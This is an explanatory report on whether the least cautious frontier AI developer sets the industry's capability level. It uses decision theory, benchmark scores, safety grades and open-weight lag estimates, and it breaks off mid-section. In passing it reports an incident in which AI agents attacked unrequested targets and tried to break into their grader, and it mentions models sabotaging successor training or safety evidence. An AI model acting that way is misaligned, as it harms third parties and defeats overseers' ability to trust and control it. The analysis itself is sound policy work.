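# Whether the most permissive frontier AI developer sets the capability level for the whole industry

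## What does it mean to say the most permissive developer sets the level?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 the American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Fortune (2026) named senior people from all four among the more than 1,200 lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". The July statement asks the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if needed. Chinese companies compete with them, often through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

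Each developer decides for itself how much computing power to spend, how capable a model to build and whether to let outsiders use it. On one view, the most permissive developer sets the capability level for the whole industry. This is the developer willing to build or release a more capable model than the others would on the same evidence of safety. On this view, a cautious company that holds back loses its rank and changes nothing else. The view is important in arguments about whether a company should ever stop on its own, but people who hold it do not always mean the same thing by it.

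### What a developer chooses

A model's capability level is how much it can do. Researchers measure it with benchmark scores or by the length of the tasks a model can finish. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the Anthropic Institute, tracks task length for Anthropic's own Claude models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could finish software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could finish tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could finish tasks that take twelve hours.

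More computing power ("compute") raises that number, and so does research that gets more out of the same compute. The two effects multiply. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives an example in which three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient produce a ninefold "effective scaleup". A developer that doubles its rate of progress completes two such steps in the time of one and achieves an 81-fold scaleup.

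Research uses a lot of compute because researchers learn mostly by running experiments. They also rely more and more on AI. According to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026. So a developer's best model helps build the next one whether or not it is released to customers.

A developer can increase or reduce each of these inputs, so restraint (training, using or releasing less capable models than it could) is a matter of degree. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reviews some options, several of which come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A company could stop improving its frontier models for a while and give all its compute to customers. It could let its researchers use only models that are some months old (nine in the group's example). It could accept a ceiling on risk, enforced by outside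 assessors, such as a 1 percent existential risk per company per month. It could also move compute from customers to safety research while leaving capability research unchanged, which might make the world safer without lowering capability.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, models two firms that each choose a speed at every date, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so it never falls. To "lower the level" can therefore only mean making capability on a given date lower than it would otherwise have been, and every claim about restraint is partly a claim about time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses "pacing" in a similar sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that it means companies take long enough to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have,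 and that it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

### The unilateralist's curse

The idea that the boldest party decides for everyone is older than its application to the AI industry, and it originally had nothing to do with profit. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help others prepare defences, or it might give somebody a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, which decides for the whole group. In another case, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the global temperature drops by almost a degree.

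Nobody in these stories is selfish. The trouble comes from the number of people who could act. Suppose that an initiative has a true value V*, the same whoever carries it out. Each of N agents estimates this value with some random error, and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. Write F for the cumulative distribution of the errors. If V* is really negative, a single agent goes ahead by mistake with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and the probability that at least one of the N does so is

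P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

If V* = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one agent alone makes the mistake about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it rises to about 50 percent with four agents and about 97 percent with twenty, the number of nations in the sulphate case. Each agent is just as careful as before, but the highest of many honest estimates tends to be above the true value, and the highest estimate is the one that leads to action. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

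Bostrom and colleagues proposed that agents in this position hold back more than their own judgement recommends. A careful agent asks what the initiative is probably worth given that everyone else considered it and declined. In one worked case, an agent with one counterpart should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and an agent with three counterparts only if it exceeds 1. Agents could also take a vote or defer to an existing law. But the paper points out that relying on national law recreates the problem among nations, since the nation that thinks best of the initiative is the most likely to permit it. The mathematics also applies in reverse. If an initiative needs everyone's participation, the most pessimistic party can block it, and an industry-wide slowdown that collapses when one company refuses has this structure.

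The curse only partly describes AI companies. Its theoretical model assumes that everyone wants the common good and that the value of acting does not depend on who acts, but a company that builds the strongest AI model gets revenue and standing that its rivals don't. Still, replacing one reckless executive would not prevent overshooting, because the curse gives reason to expect it even in an industry made up entirely of sincere and careful people, if there are enough of them and they cannot agree on the risks.

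### From whether to how much

The curse concerns a single act that someone either does or doesn't do. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, worked out the version for amounts, again with sulphate particles as the example. Each nation i has a preferred level of particles, x_i. Any nation can add particles at almost no cost and no nation can take them out again. The level y that the whole world gets is then

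y = max(x_1, x_2, …, x_n).

The nation with the most extreme preference, which the economist Weitzman called the dominant "free driver", gets the level it wants, while all the others get more than they want. A free rider, by contrast, contributes too little to a common good.

The equation has an exact counterpart in AI. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given time, so it equals the maximum of all the developers' capability levels. But while the maximum in Weitzman's model is a prediction about what sovereign states will do, in AI it is true by definition, so it cannot show that restraint is pointless. Nor does it establish which developer leads, and a leader who chooses a lower level still lowers the maximum as far as the next-highest developer's level.

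The prediction also assumes that the act is irreversible and cheap. Irreversibility is a good fit for AI, since no competitor can recall a published method or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This condition matters because Weitzman expected anarchy, with no definite outcome, where others can freely undo the act. Frontier AI is far from cheap, though. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, whereas geoengineering might take only a few aeroplanes full of sulphates. Few companies can afford to be at the AI frontier.

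The deeper difference is that the x's in Weitzman's model stand for nations' fixed preferences, and no nation becomes more capable of spraying because a neighbour sprayed first, whereas AI developers learn from one another. If a follower reaches a given level partly because the leader showed it was possible, or because the follower copied the leader's methods, then restraint by the leader would lower both developers' levels. If the follower would have reached that level on the same date anyway, Weitzman's model applies, and the leader's sacrifice lowers the highest level only by the gap between them. Most of the disagreement about unilateral restraint is over which of these cases is closer to the truth.

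### Three levels that the claim might mean

"The level" can mean the frontier itself, including models that developers never release. It can also mean the public frontier, which is the best that outsiders can use, or the general level, which most serious developers reach before long. People switch between these meanings, which makes it easy to mistake a fact about one for a fact about another.

The frontier and the public frontier differ whenever a company uses a model before releasing it. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview before its release, and the company's charts of how much code its engineers produce mark the period of internal access separately from the release. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would with no AI, though the company thinks that figure is somewhat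 too high. A company that keeps such a model off the market lowers the public frontier but not the frontier itself, and it continues to use the model to speed up its own research.

Different dangers depend on different levels. The table of capability thresholds in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates them fairly clearly. Its entries on chemical and biological weapons concern people who use a company's products or steal its model weights, so it matters how many people have access. Its entry on sabotage concerns AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets. In the near term, that means systems at work inside AI companies, where even a single model at one company could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

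A 2026 event that Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident illustrates the second kind of danger. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Other companies' caution would not protect anyone then. Such an accident does not require an especially permissive company, since Amodei says similar but milder ones happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

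Misuse works differently, because safeguards come between the capability and the harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether someone can use a system to build a weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installed and tested, while the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it and whether it will hold the model back. Someone who wants to do harm will look for a system that lets them, so the level that matters for misuse is the highest capability available anywhere without working safeguards. This can be well below the public frontier. A company with a mediocre model and no safeguards might set the level of danger from misuse, even if a much more careful company has the most capable model.

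The general level also matters because it determines how many developers could take a given dangerous step, which is the N in the formula for the unilateralist's curse. When only one company can build a certain model, the chance that it gets built depends on how cautious that company is. Once ten can, it depends on the least cautious of the ten, and any agreement not to build it has to include all of them.

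### Who holds the view, and in what form

Amodei stated the strong form plainly in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing of powerful AI systems: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." The essay then makes the same argument about states. If companies in every democratic country slowed down, it argues, authoritarian countries would carry on, and Amodei saw no way to persuade them to stop. The national version is widely accepted in the United States. Axios reported in July that labs and policymakers there fear that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China.

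Anthropic wrote a more guarded version into its policy the following month. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from February 24, 2026, says that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went on training and deploying without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", but Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it stopped promising to meet its strictest standards regardless of what rivals did. Version 3.1, from April, keeps the passage.

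That sentence is a forecast about a pause that nobody had tried. It also ranks developers by their protections, not their capability, and the company with the weakest safeguards may not have the strongest model. The remark about safety research is a separate argument that could be right even if the pause did lower the frontier, because a company that drops out of the lead may lose access to the most advanced models and influence over everyone else.

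The Anthropic Institute published its essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without people, on June 4, 2026, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The essay favours having the option to slow down or pause, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious actors catch up. Anthropic wrote that one lab could pause alone immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. The company expected that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This amounts to accepting a rule that binds all of these developers equally,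 while declining to act alone.

Showing that another developer would take the lead is not enough to establish the strong form of the claim, because it leaves open how long the change would take and where the frontier would stand in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch a leader that had stopped completely. The frontier would not advance for most of that year. Progress with that delay could still be called "nearly as fast", even though Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment.

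Amodei's later writing raises a second problem for the strong form. A leading company has more power to pull its rivals towards good practice, Amodei wrote in November, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If the leader's speed makes everyone faster, the others should slow somewhat when the leader does. The source of the argument also matters, because a company that believes its restraint would achieve nothing has a reason to keep racing, and would find that belief convenient even if it were false. Karpf, a critic of the industry, observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company calling for a slowdown was then winning the race. If Karpf is right, the developer in front was not obviously the least cautious one, although the strong form usually assumes it is.

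So the claim stands or falls on things that one can try to find out:

- Is the developer with the highest capability also the least cautious, or do money, chips and talent decide who leads?
- How long is the lag between a capability's first appearance at the leader and its appearance at a follower?
- How much cheaper is it to reproduce a capability that someone else has already demonstrated, and how much of it can a follower pick up by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one?
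- When a rival releases something, do cautious developers relax the limits they had set themselves?
- If one developer slows down alone, do the others keep their speed, slow down too, or push harder because the lead is now within reach?
- How many developers, in how many countries, would a common rule have to bind before the frontier moved more slowly?

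## Is the highest choice made by the least cautious developer?

The strong form of the claim holds only if the boldest developer is in front, or close enough to take the lead quickly. If every developer builds as far as it thinks safe, the one with the highest estimate of what is safe will have the most capable model. But developers are also limited by what they are able to build, and in late 2026 the companies with the highest capability scores also had the best safety grades.

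### How far the highest estimate overshoots

Suppose N developers each want to build the most capable model that is still safe. None of them knows the highest safe level of capability, so each estimates it and builds up to that estimate. The estimates are normally distributed, with the true level as their mean.

In the yes-or-no case of the unilateralist's curse, the question was how often somebody acts by mistake. Here it is how far above the truth the highest estimate tends to be. Measure each estimate x in standard deviations from the truth, and write φ for the normal density and Φ for its cumulative distribution. The probability that all N estimates lie below x is Φ(x)^N. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest estimate, whose average is

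E[max] = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

The integral comes to about 0.85 for three developers, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

To turn these figures into computing power, suppose that one standard deviation is a factor of three. A developer that errs by one standard deviation then estimates the safe amount of compute at either three times or a third of its true value. The factor is invented, but it shows how the error grows. With five developers, the frontier is typically at 3^1.16, or about 3.6 times the safe level. If the most optimistic developer drops out, the next most optimistic sets the frontier, at about 1.7 times the safe level.

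| Developers | Highest estimate (standard deviations above the truth) | Second-highest estimate | Frontier, as a multiple of the safe level | Frontier if the top developer drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.50 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

In this model, restraint by the top developer therefore removes about half of the frontier's compute when there are five developers, and slightly less when there are ten. The frontier doesn't depend on the developers below the top, so in the five-developer case the other four could all halve their compute and it would stay at 3.6 times the safe level.

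The figures also depend on the developers' errors being independent, which is doubtful because they read the same papers, hire one another's staff and run similar tests. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the highest of five estimates averages only 0.82 standard deviations above the truth, and the frontier is at about 2.5 times the safe level. But when the shared part of the error is large and optimistic, every developer overshoots at once, and removing the boldest one helps less.

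### Correcting for being the most optimistic

A thoughtful developer could work this out and hold back accordingly. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of their 2016 paper, compares this correction to careful bidders lowering their auction bids to avoid the winner's curse.

The correction can be very large. Suppose five developers each decide whether to build a certain model, the model is as likely to be safe as not, and each developer's tests give the right answer three times in four. One developer gets a favourable result. If the other four would also have built the model after a favourable result, and none of them has, then all four got unfavourable results, and the probability that the model is safe is 1 in 28. The developer can make this correction without seeing what the others do, because its decision affects the outcome only if they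 have all held back.

This reasoning is partly self-defeating. If all five developers followed it fully, none would ever build, and the others' inaction would no longer carry any information. In the stable outcome, each developer should go ahead after a favourable result about 43 percent of the time, if building an unsafe model is exactly as bad as missing a safe one. The chance that somebody builds an unsafe model then falls from 76 percent to 43 percent. Perfectly rational and well-meaning developers who cannot talk to one another would therefore still make the mistake fairly often.

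They would at least have no reason to abandon the correction. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considered agents who want the same things, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate. Armstrong proved that the best strategy they can all share is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can improve the outcome by departing from it alone, and these agents need no enforcement.

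AI companies want different things, and a company that corrects for its optimism gives up revenue, while rivals that don't correct for theirs keep their revenue. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that even agents with good motives would correct properly, since people at best roughly approximate ideal reasoners and real decisions seldom involve values that can be quantified.

Correction helps even when only some developers do it. In the example of five developers choosing amounts of compute, if each builds to its own estimate divided by 3.6, the highest choice equals the safe level on average. If four do this and the fifth trusts its own estimate, the frontier is about 1.6 times the safe level, compared with 3.6 times when nobody corrects. Restraint by developers below the top changes nothing once everyone has chosen, but before that any of the five might turn out to be the most optimistic, so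 caution by any of them lowers the expected frontier.

### The largest contribution and the smallest

Economists studied maxima of this kind long before the AI industry existed. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) examines how much of a public good a community gets when its members contribute voluntarily. Economists had usually assumed that the contributions add up, but Hirshleifer considered two other rules. Under the "weakest-link" rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the "best-shot" rule, it gets the largest, as when there is one overwhelmingly important prize and anybody's effort might secure it.

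Hirshleifer found that the community's shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule, and larger under the best-shot rule, than when contributions add up. Under the best-shot rule, someone who expects another person to make the biggest effort has no reason to make a slightly smaller one. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory in experiments where people moved one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it.

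The AI frontier follows the best-shot rule, since the highest capability is the one that counts. Someone who supplies a best-shot good usually bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone, but developers produce plenty of capability because they keep a good part of the benefit as revenue and share the risk with everyone, like Weitzman's free driver. They still have some incentive to wait, because a developer that lets a rival pay for the first version of a capability may be able to get its own version for less.

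Restraint, by contrast, is a weakest-link good. If all developers are equally able and each stops some distance short of what it could build, the industry stops short by the smallest of those distances, so any one developer can undo the restraint of the rest. A company that holds back further than the least restrained one does not lower the industry's capability level any more. But no developer can rely on the others to hold back in its place either, so one that wants a lower level has a reason to match whatever restraint the rest can agree on.

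Anthropic offered to slow or pause if others did. OpenAI endorsed the same option, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety grades from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, these offers applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. No company committed to moving first. Companies that saw restraint as a weakest-link good would probably behave this way, but so would companies that wanted credit for an offer nobody was likely to take up.

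*Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats the pure maximum as the extreme case in a range of "better shot" situations, where larger contributions count for more than smaller ones, but the smaller ones still count. AI development probably belongs somewhere in that range, because the leader can use methods that lower-ranked developers publish. If a mid-ranked company stopped doing research, the leader might slow down a little.

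### Willing and able

So far, every developer has been able to build whatever it chose. Real developers need chips, money, data and skilled researchers, and some have much more of these than others. Write w_i for the highest capability level that developer i is willing to reach on the evidence of safety it has, and a_i for the highest level that it is able to reach. The developer gets to the smaller of the two, and the level of the industry is

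L = max over i of min(w_i, a_i).

In a hypothetical example, a cautious developer could reach a capability level of 100 but is willing to go only to 70, while a permissive developer is willing to go to 100 but can reach only 60. The cautious developer therefore sets the industry's level at 70. If it cuts back to 50, the industry's level falls only to 60, because the permissive developer is already there. The cautious developer's 20-point cut lowers the industry's level by 10 points.

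The result depends on the gap between the two developers. If the permissive developer could reach only 40, the cautious developer's cut to 50 would have its full effect. If the permissive developer could reach 80, it would already be ahead, and the same cut would have no effect.

Under the formula, persuading the permissive developer to be a little more careful has no effect while it can reach only 60, because it is already willing to go further than it can. Its willingness would have to fall below 60 to make any difference, and even then the industry's level would drop only if the cautious developer cut back as well. Better chips for the permissive developer, however, could raise the level immediately.

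The most permissive developer sets the level when all developers are about equally able, because the formula then reduces to the highest willingness. At the opposite extreme, every developer is willing to build anything it can, so ability alone sets the level. The leader of such an industry is the richest or most skilled developer, and replacing its management with bolder people would not raise the frontier.

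Even if two companies would accept the same amount of risk, the one with better safeguards and more thorough tests may be willing to build a more capable model, because it has better evidence that the risk is small. So the company that has built the most capable model is not necessarily the most permissive. It may instead be richer or better prepared than its rivals.

A developer's willingness to release models can also increase its ability over time, because releasing a model early brings in revenue sooner, which the developer can spend on chips. The formula describes a single moment, and how long a leader's cut remains effective depends on how fast the other developers' abilities grow.

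### Capability scores and safety grades in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index. Version 5 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category covering factual knowledge and reasoning (Artificial Analysis, October 2026). Anthropic's newest model ranked first in November with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 62, up from its predecessor's 57, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Meta's Muse Wonder was much further back at 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026).

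The table lists these scores, and those of two Chinese developers, beside the grades the Future of Life Institute published in July. The numbers in brackets are grade points, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Developer | Model | Intelligence Index, October–November 2026 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | C (2.28) |
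| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | D+ (1.32) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | F (0.47) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 | D− (0.88) |

The capability and safety rankings are nearly identical. Only DeepSeek and Z.ai change places, and they are one capability point apart. If low safety grades meant high permissiveness, and permissiveness decided who leads, the developers with the lowest grades would have the highest capability scores. The result does not depend on Anthropic being first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and OpenAI has the second-best safety grade.

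Six companies are a small sample, and the institute did not grade Moonshot AI, which leaves an important gap in the table. The Chinese company's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October, above Muse Wonder.

Compute holdings would be a more direct guide to ability, but they are hard to compare because companies seldom publish how much of their compute goes into training. Counting the chips they own would also mislead, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute, while Google and Meta need a large part of theirs for other products. Meta is one of the world's biggest buyers of AI chips and still scored 21 points less than Anthropic, so chips alone evidently do not put a developer in front. Spending after training also affects the score. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task.

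### What the grades reveal about permissiveness

The safety grades are only a rough measure of how capable a model each company is willing to build. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, with no fixed weights, and the Future of Life Institute averaged the results. Many of the indicators, such as those on watermarks, user privacy, whistleblower protection and military contracts, have little to do with that willingness. A company could do well on all of these and still train the largest model it could afford.

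Two of the six areas come closer. One is existential safety, which covers a company's plans and research for controlling very advanced systems. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and all the others failed. The other is safety frameworks, the published policies that state which dangers should trigger which precautions. Anthropic got a B− for its framework and Meta a C−, while DeepSeek and Mistral, a French developer, failed. These grades also rise with capability, but they measure the quality of a policy, not the point at which it would make a company stop.

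A company can become more permissive and keep its rank. The institute reported that the four companies with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The institute grades companies against a fixed standard, not against each other, and the highest grade is a C+, so the leader may still not be careful enough even if it is the most careful company in the industry.

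A low grade may reflect poor disclosure rather than poor practice, and the institute, which relied mainly on public information, acknowledged that it often cannot tell which. Four of the nine companies, including DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI, did not answer its survey. Larger companies also have more people to write policies and fill in questionnaires, which alone would tend to make safety grades rise with capability scores.

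A developer's permissiveness is also hard to observe, because outsiders see only the capability level it reaches, which is the smaller of what it is willing to do and what it is able to do. When a company with a weak model releases everything it has, outsiders learn that it was willing to go that far, but not where it would have stopped. The clearest evidence of a limit comes from a company that withholds a more capable model, as Anthropic did for a time with Claude Mythos Preview, though even that is evidence about its willingness to release a model, not its willingness to build one. The developers whose permissiveness matters most to the argument have often never had a model capable enough to test their limits.

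### A permissive developer close behind

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is the strongest counterexample to the pattern in the table. Of the American developers, it best fits the description of a permissive one. It got an F, with 0.65 grade points, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and no procedure linking a breach of the company's risk thresholds to a deployment decision, which makes the thresholds effectively non-binding.

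In August, a month after those grades came out, the company's Grok 4.6 scored 61, two points below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). In the formula's terms, a developer with few visible limits on its willingness had nearly the highest ability. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both held back that month, the public frontier would have fallen by only two points on this measure.

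The gap may have been larger than it looked, because the August score comes from an older version of the index. When Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one (counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had yet to be released) grew from 3 points to 12 without any change in the models. On the new version, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50, which left SpaceXAI at least eight points behind the leader. Part of that gap came from the new tests and part from models the leaders had released since August. The top position also changes quickly. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, found that no model since GPT-4 had led for much more than three months.

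By November, the next developer in line was OpenAI, which had the second-best safety grade and was not especially permissive. If Anthropic had held its best model to a score of 50 and OpenAI had carried on as before, OpenAI would have taken the lead and the public frontier would have stood at 62 instead of 65. Anthropic would have given up 15 points to lower the frontier by 3.

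## How quickly do rivals match a new capability?

If Anthropic held back and OpenAI took the lead, the public frontier would fall by a few index points. Points don't measure how long the restraint would delay progress, so researchers also measure the lag between models in days or months. Most published lags compare open-weight models with closed ones, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these figures also show roughly how far Chinese companies are behind American ones.

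### Measuring a lag

A follower's lag is the time between the leader first reaching a given score and the follower first reaching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over long periods. On November 4, 2026, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on that index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

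By December 3 the same model was 93 days behind. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so its size depends on when one measures it. If Moonshot released a model every four months, each 64 days behind on arrival, its lag would climb to about 186 days before each new release and average about 125.

The dates can be wrong because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The measured lag is too short if the leader delayed releasing a finished model, and too long if the follower did. Artificial Analysis was already testing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before the weights were public, so Moonshot had caught up sooner than the 64-day figure indicates.

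The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. Once the leader gets nearly every question right, the benchmark can't measure its further progress, and followers seem to catch up. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history of open models into eras and judges models from 2022 to 2024 by benchmarks from that time. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare models even after individual tests have become too easy.

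Developers can also tune their models to a test, or fail to remove its questions from their training data. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) looks for this by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. Open models trail by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones. The paper suggests that the gap in real work is larger still, but calls this speculation.

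Some of the difference may have other causes. OpenAI funded one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems, which could have inflated its models' scores. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

### Estimates from 2026

Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by four months on average since January, up from the three months it estimated the previous October. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, based on the length of tasks that models can finish.

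In cybersecurity the lags tend to be longer. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested two open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, the better model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry and Jaeho Lee for Epoch AI in October, estimated the lag of the newer GLM-5.3 from an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

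In his November essay, Amodei described American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This was his judgement, and he did not publish a method for it.

| Source | Who is following | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best Chinese open-weight model | Long-run general index, December 3 | 93 days |
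| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, best American open-weight model | Same | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General index, average from January to May | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
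| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Government cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Amodei | American rivals | Judgement | Rarely more than a few months |
| Amodei | Chinese companies | Judgement | Rarely more than 6–12 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Amodei gives upper limits that hold most of the time, so his figures are compatible with an average lag of three or four months. Raschka takes the follower's best score and measures how long ago the leader reached an equivalent one. *How far behind are open models?* sets a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and averages how long each gap had lasted when a new open model closed it.

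This method gives longer lags when a follower jumps several thresholds at once. One reader asked what would happen if DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 40 percent on a reasoning benchmark. It would match the models that first reached the highest thresholds after about five months, and those that first reached the lower ones after eight or nine months. The reply was that most of these lags would probably count.

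Lags also differ by skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but it did badly in the joint British and American cyberattack tests described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported an overall score of 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Open models are also about seven months behind at working out from photos how to assemble IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

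A sudden jump by the leader can also lengthen the lag. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared in April 2026. The British institute compared open models with closed ones from before that jump, and warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would repeat it. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that comparable models had arrived, about five months after Mythos Preview. "Comparable" meant that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattack tools on its own, which is a looser test than an equal score.

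It is unclear whether lags are getting longer or shorter. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) shows the lag shrinking from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* shows it growing since January 2025. The results conflict partly because the first trend starts with DeepSeek V3, an ordinary chatbot model that was far behind, while the second starts with DeepSeek's R1, which came out a month later and was much closer.

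### How DeepSeek matched o1

R1 was DeepSeek's response to OpenAI's o1, the first widely used "reasoning" model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. The company announced that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reasoning that led to good answers. It also published graphs showing that accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question.

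Rivals therefore learned that the approach worked and roughly how much they could gain by spending more on it, but not the algorithm, the training data or the size of the model. OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users only a summary, so a competitor could not simply collect the reasoning and train on it.

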